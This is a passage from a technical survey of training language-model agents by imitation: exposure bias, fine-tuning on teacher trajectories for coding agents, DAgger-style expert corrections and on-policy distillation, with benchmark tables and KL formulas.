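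Rohatgi and colleagues also ask whether a faster algorithm could do nearly as well, using simplified language models in which only the final layer learns. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce C to much less than a power of T. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an algorithm can lower C to about T/K by learning the sequence in blocks of K tokens, but the computing time grows exponentially with K.

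Developers who have the teacher's token probabilities can remove the dependence on W, though not the dependence on T. They mix a very small share of the teacher's probability into the student's before taking the logarithm, so that no demonstrated action has a probability close to zero. A larger student reduces ε² itself, which is the theoretical case for larger students.

### Early evidence that language models recover

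Researchers had doubted the exposure-bias argument well before this theory. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles. They gave it 20 words from an article, followed by 20 to 60 more words from either the article or the model's own continuation. The model then wrote another 20 words. If errors accumulate, these last words should be worse after the model's own text than after the article's, and the gap should grow as the added passage gets longer.

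The difference was very small. On automatic measures of quality and diversity, real text gave an advantage of about 1% at most, which grew little or not at all as the passage lengthened. Human raters scored quality from 0 to 5. Their average scores were 3.74 after real text and 3.72 after the model's text when the passage had 20 words, and 3.61 and 3.59 when it had 60. Ratings of how well the new words fitted the preceding text differed by 0.11 to 0.13, and this gap did not clearly grow with length either.

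He and colleagues then shuffled the words of a real passage, and the advantage of intact text rose to between 6% and 10%. In a separate set-up, they used a large model in place of the source of real text, so that they could measure exactly a smaller model's error on the next word. Shuffling nearly doubled this error, while the model's own text raised it by only 1% to 3%. The effect of shuffling also faded as the model wrote more. He and colleagues suggest that this capacity for self-recovery stops errors from accumulating.

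Differences in method help reconcile these results with Arora and colleagues' finding that errors accumulate. He and colleagues sampled from the model's full distribution and tested passages of up to about 100 words, while Arora and colleagues used much longer texts and saw the most accumulation when the model kept choosing likely continuations. He and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that ignored all previous words would pass their test. Returning to fluent prose is also easier than returning to a task. A model that goes off track while writing a biography can invent a plausible next sentence, but a coding agent that goes off track still has to fix the original bug.

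### More and broader demonstrations

The best practical support for this view comes from coding agents. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 and 32 billion parameters entirely by supervised fine-tuning. They used about 18,000 usable trajectories from a 480-billion-parameter teacher model, which worked on real GitHub bugs and on bugs the researchers had inserted into working code. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, the smaller model's score rose from 7.6% to 42.2% and the larger model's from 23.2% to 52.6%.

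*Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports a similar result for a 72-billion-parameter model that had first learned a fixed routine for locating and repairing bugs. Fine-tuning on 5,016 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought it to 48.6%. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses fine-tuning on long trajectories, followed by reinforcement learning. The table also includes DeepSWE and CWM, two earlier models that Tao and colleagues use for comparison.

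| Model | Parameters | Training for the task | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego | 8 billion | SFT | 42.2% |
| DeepSWE | 32 billion | RL | 42.2% |
| Kimi-Dev | 72 billion | SFT on agent trajectories | 48.6% |
| SWE-Lego | 32 billion | SFT | 52.6% |
| CWM | 32 billion | Continued pretraining, SFT and RL | 53.9% |
| SWE-Master | 32 billion | SFT, then RL | 61.4% |

These models differ in their starting points, teachers and scaffolds, so the table can't isolate the effect of the training method. Some scores may also be inflated, because older versions of the benchmark left the correct fix in the repository's history. With that history available, the larger SWE-Lego model scored 57.6%. The table shows that imitation alone can match some agents trained with RL, but a model trained with both scored highest.

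The evidence on student size is mixed. Training on the same demonstrations narrowed the larger SWE-Lego student's lead over the smaller one from 15.6 points to 10.4, which would be surprising if the smaller student's capacity were the main obstacle.

Tao and colleagues' analysis of failures gives indirect evidence that more training on demonstrations can reduce drift. After the first pass through the data, 35% of the smaller student's failures came from running out of turns after it had found the right place to edit. With further training, the main causes became faulty fixes and edits in the wrong place. Agents that drift often run out of turns, so this shift may reflect less drift, although an agent may also run out of turns because it works slowly.

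Some of the SWE-Lego demonstrations failed or contained mistakes. Adding 4,000 failed runs in which the teacher had at least found the right file raised the smaller student's score from 41.0% to 42.2%. Tao and colleagues also kept the teacher's mistaken commands in the context but excluded them from the loss, which raised each student's score by about 2 points. *Terminal-World* (2026) found that removing failed runs from the training data of command-line agents hurt performance more than shrinking the dataset did, which fits Lan and colleagues' results on discarded failures.

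Data from outside agent work can also add breadth to the training set. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on agent trajectories alone made a model worse at interacting with its tools, and that mixing in general instruction data improved its performance as an agent. By contrast, *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model's scores rose on three command-line benchmarks with different tasks after fine-tuning only on successful reconstructions of scientific workflows.

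Demonstrations can be improved without adding more data. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) selected and improved coding trajectories based on the quality of individual steps. Fine-tuning on only 1,800 of them raised success by up to 10.8 points over ordinary filtering by outcome, and the resulting agents cost about 15% less to run.

### Demonstrations close to the student's own distribution

Training a model on a strong model's demonstrations can make it worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models on solutions to mathematics problems written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The model that had only been pretrained improved, but the two that had already been post-trained got worse. Zhang and colleagues argue that training a model to imitate text very unlike its own output disrupts what it has already learned.

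They measure this mismatch for each token by adding the log of its probability to the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. If ten tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.1 and a score of 0. If the model gives 0.9 to one token and 0.1 to another, the second token scores about −2, even though its probability is also 0.1. The score averages zero on the model's own text, and strongly negative values suggest that the text came from elsewhere. The test is incomplete because text that always used the model's most likely token would score above zero.

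Zhang and colleagues use this idea in two ways. The first is a modified loss, which gives less weight to tokens with strongly negative scores, whereas ordinary SFT pushes hardest on the least probable tokens. The second, called hinted decoding, rewrites the demonstrations:

1. The student attempts every problem once, and its correct solutions go straight into the training data.
2. For each problem it got wrong, one copy of the student sees the teacher's solution and tries to restate it, while another copy sees only the question.
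3. The two copies choose each token together. The copy with the solution has more influence where it is confident, which tends to be at the critical steps. The other copy has more influence where several wordings would do.
4. Once the reasoning is finished, the copy without the solution writes the final answer alone. Faulty reasoning then tends to produce a wrong answer, which a filter can remove.

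The table gives average scores on three sets of competition problems.

| Training | Pretrained model | Instruction-tuned model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 33.5% | 43.6% |
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 23.9% | 30.1% | 39.4% |
| DPO on pairs chosen from 16 attempts | 22.4% | 34.5% | 43.4% |
| SFT with simple restatement of the solutions | 25.0% | 35.1% | 43.7% |
| SFT with hinted decoding | 25.5% | 36.6% | 44.6% |
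| Hinted decoding and the modified loss | 27.4% | 36.2% | 43.8% |

Most of the improvement over plain SFT comes from changing the data. Even simple restatement removes the harm to the two post-trained models, and hinted decoding adds about 0.5 to 1.5 points. The modified loss helps only the pretrained model. The margins over DPO are about 0.5 to 5 points. In one of the paper's two published abstracts, the results are described as "surpassing" DPO and a related method, but in the *Towards On-Policy SFT* abstract on the conference website, they are described as "on par".

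Zhang and colleagues tested their method only on mathematics and left agents to future work. Rewriting an agent's demonstrations would be harder, because changing a command may change the environment's reply, and every later turn would then have to be rerun. The method also takes some of its data from the student's own attempts, so its success is stronger evidence for training on text close to the student's distribution than for imitating a teacher alone.

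## The view that an expert should correct the student on its own trajectories

Some researchers would still use an expert, but have it choose actions in the states the student reaches, including those that follow the student's mistakes. The student then trains on inputs that include its mistakes and learns the expert's responses to them.

### How DAgger works

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the best-known version of this idea. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* sets it out as a loop:

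1. The expert performs the task, and the first student trains on these demonstrations.
2. The student and the expert share control of new runs. At each step the expert acts with probability β and the student with probability 1 − β.
3. The expert labels every state in these runs with the action it would take there, whoever was in control.
4. The new pairs of states and actions join all the earlier ones, and the next student trains on the whole collection.
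5. β falls, and steps 2 to 4 repeat. At the end, the developer keeps the student that does best in validation.

If the student opens the wrong file at turn 3, the expert labels that turn with the command that opens the right file. It labels turn 4 with what it would do with the wrong file open, such as going back to the folder listing. The student trains on both labels but never on its own wrong command.

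Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tried DAgger on two video games. In a racing game, a student that cloned a human driver did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the student stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned student often got stuck against an obstacle, a position it had never seen in training. The DAgger students also reached such positions, but the expert labelled those positions, and later students learned to get free.

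When the student had full control from the second round on, the early data contained many nearly identical examples of Mario stuck in the same place. Halving β each round instead gave more varied data and a slightly better player, which travelled 3,030 units on average rather than 2,980, on stages about 4,200 units long. Cutting β by only a tenth each round made learning much slower.

### What the guarantee covers

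The proof treats training as a repeated game. In each round the learner picks a policy, and its loss is that policy's disagreement with the expert on the states the policy reaches. The learner's regret is its average loss over all rounds minus that of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight. Training on all the data so far drives the regret towards zero, provided that the loss is strongly convex (curved like a bowl, with a single lowest point). The students' average loss on their own states then approaches that of the best single policy, and at least one student must do as well as the average. For that student,

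J(student) ≤ J(expert) + u · T · ε_N + O(1)

Here J is the expected total cost of a run, and u is again the cost of the worst single mistake. ε_N is the error of the best policy in hindsight on the states from all N rounds, and O(1) is a term that doesn't grow with T. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the expert's share of control must fall towards zero.

The bound has the same form as the earlier uTε bound, which assumed a student with a low error rate on its own states. DAgger is a procedure for finding such a student, but it succeeds only if one exists. If the student is too small to match the expert across the whole collection, ε_N stays large. The loss of a neural network also isn't convex in its weights, so the theorem is a reason to try DAgger on language models but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

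### Counting what a mistake costs

DAgger gives every disagreement with the expert the same weight. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate. A student that drives off the cliff immediately can therefore have a very low error rate.

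An alternative, AggreVaTe, lets the student act until a random step, tries one action, and then gives the expert control for the rest of the run. The action's label is the total cost from that step on, called the cost-to-go. The student learns to choose actions with a low cost-to-go, so it treats driving off a cliff as far worse than a clumsy turn. AggreVaTe's guarantee has no factor u because its error term already measures how much each wrong choice raises the cost-to-go.

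The cost-to-go is calculated as if the expert will be driving afterwards. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road along a cliff that only the expert can drive safely, and a longer road that the student could manage. The short road has the lower cost-to-go, so the student learns to take it and eventually falls. A coding agent could have the same problem if its teacher preferred a large rewrite that only the teacher could finish.

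### Letting the expert finish the student's attempt

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) use similar runs to train coding agents in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*. The student starts the task, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 an expert takes over and works until it submits a patch. The expert sees the whole history, reformatted to suit it, with no mention that another model wrote the earlier turns. Lauffer and colleagues keep the run only if the patch passes the tests, and train the student only on the expert's turns.

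In one example, a program that checks configuration files ignored its own list of files to skip. The student spent 29 turns reading three source files, often rereading the same 50-line pieces. The expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then read two more pieces and noticed that the code accepted a single string but not a list. It wrote a script to reproduce the bug and then fixed the code.

In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer gives two practical reasons against asking the expert at every step, as DAgger does. The expert must process the student's history afresh for each query, but only once if it takes over from the student in a single switch. The switch also produces a finished attempt, which can be tested, unlike a single corrective action.

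The drawback is that after the expert takes over, only its first turn follows a history written entirely by the student. By its tenth turn, the history includes nine of its own turns, and the states look more and more like those the expert would reach by itself. Both versions of Li and colleagues' adaptation of DAgger query the expert at every state.

| Method | Who acts | What the student learns from |
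|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Expert or student, chosen afresh at each step | Expert's action in every state |
| AggreVaTe | Student, then one trial action, then expert | Cost of the rest of the run |
| Lauffer and colleagues | Student up to a random turn, then expert | Expert's turns in runs that pass the tests |
| Li and colleagues, mixed turns | Teacher or student, chosen afresh at each turn | Teacher's action in every state |
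| Li and colleagues, student prefix | Student up to a random turn, then teacher | Teacher's action in every state |

Li and colleagues call their last version "AggreVaTe-style", but it uses only AggreVaTe's rollout structure. It trains the student to imitate the teacher's actions and does not use a cost-to-go.

### Measuring drift with embeddings

Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far students drift from their expert. They used two students, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had already been fine-tuned on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trajectories. They ran each model 50 times on each of 10 tasks. An embedding model, which represents a text as a list of 4,096 numbers, turned the history at each turn into a point. The researchers then fitted Gaussian distributions to groups of 10 student points and 10 expert points and calculated the Fréchet distance d between them:

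d² = |μ_S − μ_E|² + tr(Σ_S + Σ_E − 2(Σ_S Σ_E)^½)

The first term measures how far apart the centres μ of the two groups are. The second compares their covariances Σ, which describe how the points spread out (tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix).

The distance dipped until about turn 10, then rose sharply until turn 30 and more slowly after that. Groups drawn from the expert's own runs stayed close throughout, so the growth wasn't due only to runs spreading out over time. The larger student drifted about as far as the smaller one.

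This is direct evidence that a student's histories move away from its expert's even after imitation training. It is weaker evidence that errors compound, because a different history isn't necessarily a worse one. A student that fixed the bug by another route, or wrote in another style, would also move away. The quadratic argument depends on the student acting worse in unfamiliar states, which this measurement doesn't test. Ten points are also very few for estimating a spread in 4,096 dimensions.

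### Scores with corrected trajectories

For the main experiment, Lauffer and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 2,000 expert trajectories and then compared different kinds of further data.

| Further training data | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 expert trajectories | 34.4% |
| 3,000 expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected and 961 expert trajectories | 39.0% |
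| 961 corrected and 2,000 expert trajectories | 40.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the second and fourth rows, which use almost the same number of trajectories. Replacing half of the expert's trajectories with corrected ones helped the student solve 23 more of the 500 tasks. Scores near 39% on 500 tasks have a standard error of about 2 points, so this gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The difference between 39.0% and 40.0% could easily be chance. In early experiments, a mixture also worked better than either kind of data alone. Corrections seem to complement full demonstrations rather than replace them, perhaps because a run that the student began rarely shows the expert starting a task well.

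The gains depended on how Lauffer and colleagues prepared the data. Their filter removed any run with the same action three times in a row or with 20 or more consecutive file-reading commands. They tested the filter and the masking of the student's turns separately. The smaller student learned from a 32-billion-parameter open model instead of Claude.

| Training | 7 billion parameters, SWE-bench Lite | 32 billion parameters, SWE-bench Verified |
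|---|---|---|
| Before corrections | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| With corrections | 17% | 40% |
| Without masking the student's turns | 17% | 31.8% |
| Without filtering repetitive runs | 11% | 36.4% |

The filter removed only 8.5% of the smaller student's runs and 3.6% of the larger one's, and all the removed runs had passed the tests. Leaving them in made the smaller student worse than before training. A run with a loop adds dozens of nearly identical actions to the training data, so a few such runs can have a large influence.

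Lauffer and colleagues also report that later switches help more. They sorted corrected runs by the turn at which the expert took over and trained on 372 runs from each group, together with 372 expert trajectories. The scores were 31% for switches at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. This order is consistent with longer student histories being more useful, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only eight tasks, and the student already scored 31.2% before this training, so the experiment can't settle whether later switches help more.

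GPT-5 classified the failures. Among failed runs that never submitted a patch, the share stuck in loops was 58.0% for the original student, 50.0% after training on 3,000 expert trajectories, and 53.7% after training on the best mixture. If corrections mainly taught the student to escape loops, the mixture should have had the lowest share.

### Why the student's own successes did not help

Lauffer and colleagues also trained students on their own complete attempts, using only those that passed the tests and the repetition filter. These attempts come from the states the student visits, yet training on them improved the 7-billion-parameter student's score little or not at all and severely lowered the 32-billion-parameter student's. The masking results at 32 billion parameters are consistent with this: training on the student's turns as well as the expert's removed nearly all of the benefit.

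The tests check only the final patch. A run can pass after a dozen pointless searches, and fine-tuning then makes each of those searches more likely. The student already gives its useful actions a high probability, so training on them adds little, while its bad habits get stronger. The filter also favours easy tasks, since only 36% of the larger student's attempts passed. Forgetting may also contribute.

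None of this explains why the smaller student was not harmed. One difference is that all of its training sets included 1,000 of Claude's original trajectories, which may have protected it. Its expert was also an open model trained on trajectories from the same collection, so the expert's turns may have been more like the student's. That would make masking less important.

This result doesn't rule out a student learning from itself. When Zhang and colleagues trained their testbench writer on its own repairs, they kept the repair of each draft that most improved coverage. As the student approached its teacher's level, these repairs became competitive with the teacher's. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues filtered individual repairs, whereas Lauffer and colleagues filtered whole runs. Fine-tuning on successes also doesn't fully test RL, which learns from failed attempts too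 and keeps sampling new attempts.

The finding partly supports the case for expert corrections, because it suggests that the student's states are useful when someone supplies better actions for them, and that visiting those states is not enough by itself.

### Mixing teacher and student turns

Li and colleagues stay closer to DAgger. They trained students of 4 and 8 billion parameters on bug-fixing tasks, with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. Training ran for five rounds, each with new attempts at 512 tasks. In the mixed version, the scaffold chose the teacher or the student at random for each turn. In the prefix version, the student acted alone for up to 40 turns, with longer prefixes in later rounds, and the teacher then finished the task.

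Li and colleagues compared the method with on-policy distillation, SFT on the teacher's successful trajectories, and GRPO, an RL method that scores each attempt against others at the same task. They tested all the students on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that ran in their set-up.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
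| SFT | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student prefix, teacher completion | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Mixed turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Mixed turns did best at both sizes, beating SFT by 4.4 and 6.4 points. The GRPO result is a weak test of RL, because GRPO used only 293 tasks, with eight attempts at each and three passes through the set, while the other methods drew on 2,338 tasks. The students also started from a low success rate, so in many groups all eight attempts probably failed and contributed nothing to training.

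The comparison with SFT has a similar problem. Only 684 of the teacher's trajectories passed the tests and entered the SFT data, while the mixed version kept every run that ended in a valid submission, whether or not the patch worked. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the 4-billion-parameter students at equal numbers of training samples, on 100 tasks from the benchmark. Mixed turns reached 26% with the most data, while SFT peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

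The teacher also kept more control than the name DAgger suggests. It took all the turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the last three, so the student took only about 28% overall. Even in the last rounds, the student had only about a 1% chance of taking any given five turns in a row, so it rarely drifted far before the teacher stepped in. The experiment supports training on states with a few recent student mistakes in them, but it hardly tests training on the long, confused histories that a weak agent produces alone. The prefix version contains more of these histories, and it scored 2.5 to 2.8 points lower.

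Li and colleagues measured drift differently from Lauffer and colleagues. They let the 4-billion-parameter students attempt 100 tasks alone and calculated the reverse KL from the teacher at each token. This compares the two models' predictions in the same state, so it is closer to a measure of whether the student acts badly there. During SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. With mixed turns, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. Covariate shift would produce the rise seen in SFT, but so could overfitting to the demonstrations. A low divergence means only that the student agrees with its teacher, which may be wrong in an unfamiliar state.

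Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the 4-billion-parameter students' failures into categories. Before training, the student submitted a patch in 52.1% of its runs, and GRPO barely changed this. SFT, on-policy distillation and both of Li and colleagues' versions raised the figure to at least 97%, so much of what these methods share is that they teach the student to submit a patch. Among submitted patches that failed, syntax and runtime errors made up 20.3% after SFT and 15.9% after mixed turns. Edits to the wrong file made up 23.8% after SFT and 15.7% with the prefix version. Among runs without a submission, Li and colleagues report fewer loops with mixed turns than with distillation, but each trained student had only about 7 to 13 such runs.

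### A comparison that changes only the history

Both coding studies changed several things at once. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) separately varied which model produced the history and which produced the current action. They tested three models with 8 or 14 billion parameters in four environments, including household tasks and online shopping. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student that received written advice about the task.

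Training on student histories gave a higher success rate than training on teacher histories in 10 of 12 combinations of model and environment, with the teacher writing the action in both cases. The gain averaged 2.1 points and ranged from −0.6 to 3.9. Training on teacher histories alone had already raised success rates from 7–42% to 70–85%, so the source of the history made a fairly small difference to ordinary scores.

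The choice between student and teacher histories mattered more for recovery from mistakes. Between 83% and 85% of the student histories contained an uncorrected mistake, compared with 14% to 19% of the teacher histories. Gao and colleagues restarted the trained 14-billion-parameter students from histories that contained a mistake. The student trained on student histories and teacher actions most often corrected the mistake and finished the task. Students trained on teacher histories did well from the start of a task but had no such advantage when restarted after a mistake. Results were the worst of the four combinations when the student wrote both the history and the beginning of the action, as in token-level distillation.

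### What corrections cost

An expert that answers in every state is expensive, and a filter that keeps only successful runs discards some of the expert's work. On a harder set of tasks, only 12% of Lauffer and colleagues' corrected runs passed. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* includes runs that a filter later discards in the teacher's cost. An 8-billion-parameter student first learned command-line tasks from 1,520 demonstrations. With three-turn teacher corrections added on 760 tasks, it scored 5.4 points higher than a student trained on the best set of demonstrations alone, at 83% lower teacher cost. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was wide, from 0.4 to 10.4 points. On questions that required several Wikipedia searches, a 3-billion-parameter student gained 0.5 points at 20% lower cost.

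The teacher often didn't have to finish the task. On the command line, extending the correction from one turn to three raised the score by 7.8 points and the cost by 11%, and letting the teacher continue to the end didn't clearly raise the score further. In household tasks, however, three-turn corrections scored 3.8 points lower than full completions. Asking for help only after the student had failed reduced the teacher's cost by 30% to 42%. On the Wikipedia questions, RL needed four to six times the computing cost to match one-turn corrections.

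Corrections need only the expert's text, so the expert can be a closed commercial model. The developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to use as the expert. Lauffer and colleagues suggest people, extra computation or hints as substitutes. Gao and colleagues showed that hints can work, since their teacher was the same model as the student but had better instructions.

### When the expert gives poor advice

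DAgger assumes that the expert's action is worth copying in any state. The Mario planner met this assumption because it could see the game's internal state and simulate what would happen next. A language model acting as the expert sees only the history, and a long history full of confidently stated mistakes may mislead it. In Gao and colleagues' data, the teacher noticed a smaller share of the uncorrected mistakes in student histories than in teacher histories, but it dealt with the mistakes it noticed about equally often in both.

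Looking back over a finished run may make mistakes easier to find. In *PivotOPD* (2026), a teacher reads the run and its outcome, picks several turns where the student may have gone wrong, and names a better action for each. In 77.8% of failed runs on household tasks, at least one pick was within one turn of the crucial mistake, as identified by a program that knew the best solution. This was at least twice the rate for random picks, but in more than a fifth of the failed runs, no pick came that close.

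*PIVOT* (2026) describes a related difficulty for token-level distillation, where a teacher may favour both continuing a faulty line of reasoning and correcting it. An expert that writes its own turn has to do one or the other, but its later turns can still be poor training examples. On the Wikipedia questions, dropping everything after the third turn of a successful rescue removed 1.6% of the training text and raised accuracy by 0.3 points, probably because long rescues come from a teacher that was struggling itself.

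### Corrections go out of date

Corrections address the mistakes of a particular student, so they become less relevant as training changes that student. Lauffer and colleagues collected their corrections on trajectories from a fixed student. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest repeating the collection during training.

*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a repeated process for an agent that operates apps through their screens. A teacher scores each of the student's steps and takes over when the student goes wrong. As the easy errors disappear from new runs, the corrections concentrate on the harder ones. Gao and colleagues collected new student histories after every round and saw a similar change. The histories contained fewer uncorrected mistakes over time, and the teacher noticed more of those that remained.

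What to do with corrections from earlier rounds is less clear. DAgger keeps them all, and its proof depends on the student doing well across all rounds combined. Zhang and colleagues got better results by training on each stage's data in turn than by pooling the same data, and they argue that early examples dilute the later, more relevant ones. Their student continued from its previous weights, so it could retain some of what it had learned from the earlier data. Li and colleagues also update the student on each new batch, which keeps the states current but gives up DAgger's pooling of data across rounds.

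## Distillation on the student's own outputs

DAgger needs the expert to write out an action in each state the student reaches. On-policy distillation takes less work from the teacher, which only has to process the student's finished text and return the probability it gives to each token.

### From teacher text to student text

Distillation on the teacher's text can use either the sampled tokens alone, as SFT does, or the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information. Either way, the student trains only in states that the teacher reached. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) notes that recorded teacher trajectories need no new runs during training, whereas student trajectories need fresh generation and, for agents, a live environment.

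*TurnOPD* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces on-policy distillation of language models to two earlier methods. MiniLLM (Gu and colleagues, 2023) trained the student on its own samples with reverse KL. GKD (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) mixed student samples with fixed data and compared several measures of the distance between the student and the teacher. In 2025 the Qwen team at Alibaba used on-policy distillation to train its smaller Qwen3 models from larger ones.

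### Forward and reverse KL

For a state s, with π_T for the teacher and π_S for the student, the two standard measures of distance are

forward KL = Σ π_T(a | s) · log[ π_T(a | s) / π_S(a | s) ]

reverse KL = Σ π_S(a | s) · log[ π_S(a | s) / π_T(a | s) ]

Both sums run over the possible actions and are zero if the models agree exactly. Forward KL weights each action by the teacher's probability of taking it, and reverse KL by the student's.

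Suppose an agent has opened the wrong file. The teacher assigns a probability of 0.49 to each of two good options, going back to the folder listing and searching again, and 0.02 to editing the wrong file. The table compares two imperfect students.

| | Folder listing | New search | Edit wrong file | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
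| Student B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Student A nearly always does something sensible, while Student B edits the wrong file a third of the time. Forward KL still favours B, because A almost never takes an option that the teacher uses half the time. Reverse KL favours A. Researchers call it mode-seeking because a student can score well by settling on one of the teacher's good options, which is often sufficient for an agent.

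On-policy distillation usually averages the reverse KL over the N tokens the student wrote:

L = E[ (1/N) · Σₜ Σᵥ π_S(v | sₜ) · log( π_S(v | sₜ) / π_T(v | sₜ) ) ]

Here v runs over the whole vocabulary, and E is the average over trajectories sampled from the student. The loss does not cover the environment's replies. A vocabulary can have over 100,000 tokens, so many implementations use only the token yₜ that the student actually wrote:

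dₜ = log π_S(yₜ | sₜ) − log π_T(yₜ | sₜ)

Averaged over the student's possible choices, dₜ equals the inner sum. Its negative is the weight given earlier for on-policy distillation.

### The Thinking Machines recipe

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post published by the American AI company in October 2025, sets out a simple version of the method:

1. Start from a student that SFT has already brought fairly close to the teacher.
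2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the student, and record the probability it gave each token.
3. Run the teacher over these answers once to get its probability for each of the same tokens.
4. Calculate dₜ for each token and use −dₜ as the advantage.
5. Update the student with an ordinary RL loss, and repeat with new samples.

The initial SFT matters because the student can't learn from tokens it never samples. SFT can make such tokens more likely, and training with reverse KL then teaches the student which of them to prefer. The method needs no reward model, and it works on incomplete answers because the teacher scores each token separately. If RL code already penalises distance from a reference model, a developer can implement the method by replacing that model with the teacher.

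Results the Qwen team reported for an 8-billion-parameter model inspired the post. AIME'24 consists of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on teacher text | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Followed by RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

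On-policy distillation scored higher than RL with a tenth of the computing time.

Thinking Machines then ran its own test with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 prompts with another model's solutions brought it to 60% on AIME'24, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts, then raised it to 70%. The company extrapolated from the SFT scores that SFT would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, but did not run that training. Compared with that estimate, on-policy distillation needed 9 times less computation if the teacher's solutions already existed, and about 30 times less if the teacher had to write them. Both figures depend on the extrapolation and exclude the computation used to train the teacher.

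A second experiment compared distillation with RL more directly. The company trained the base model with RL for 70 steps and used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. This student reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation in total. According to the post, RL uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, while distillation only has to copy one that has already been found.

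The fixed teacher also seems to matter. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on samples of its own output, the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The post suggests that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model and the remaining samples become off-policy. In on-policy distillation, the samples come from the student as it changes, and the teacher provides the same target throughout. Lauffer and colleagues' students had no such target when they trained on their own successful runs, and they gained little or got worse.

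### What the token scores leave out

The recipe scores each token only by its own dₜ. A fuller version would also count what happens later:

advantage at t = −(dₜ + γ · dₜ₊₁ + γ² · dₜ₊₂ + …)

The discount γ controls how much later disagreement counts against an earlier token, and Thinking Machines sets it to zero. The company acknowledges that a positive discount is more correct mathematically but found that it did not improve results.

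With γ = 0, a token's reward or penalty does not depend on the states it leads to. Suppose the teacher and the student would each open either of two similar files with probability 0.5. Then dₜ is zero whichever file the student opens. If the student always makes mistakes after opening the second file, its later tokens are penalized, but the choice of file is not. The student may learn to handle the second file better without learning to avoid it.

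The score also depends on everything the student has already written. In one example from the post, a 4-billion-parameter student answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer was zero, because the ice would melt, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter model that could solve the problem itself, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but it gave a high probability to the wrong final answer because that answer followed from the text before it.

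In this case the penalty fell where the argument went wrong, which is where it was most useful. The post calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. But after the student makes a mistake, the teacher may also assign high probability to continuing it, so a low loss late in a run doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is correct.

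### Teachers on long student histories

These results come from single answers, mostly in mathematics. An agent's mistakes also change what the environment sends back, so after some turns the teacher may have to score text in a situation it would rarely reach itself.

In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They trained Qwen3 students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The KL divergence between student and teacher grew during training, and the success rate fell almost to zero. Training stabilized for larger students, but their total divergence over a trajectory started at around 1,000 and was still around 60 at the end of training. For a 3-billion-parameter student, the divergence also rose from turn to turn within a trajectory. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the student was failing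 to imitate the teacher or the teacher's own predictions were uncertain in these states.

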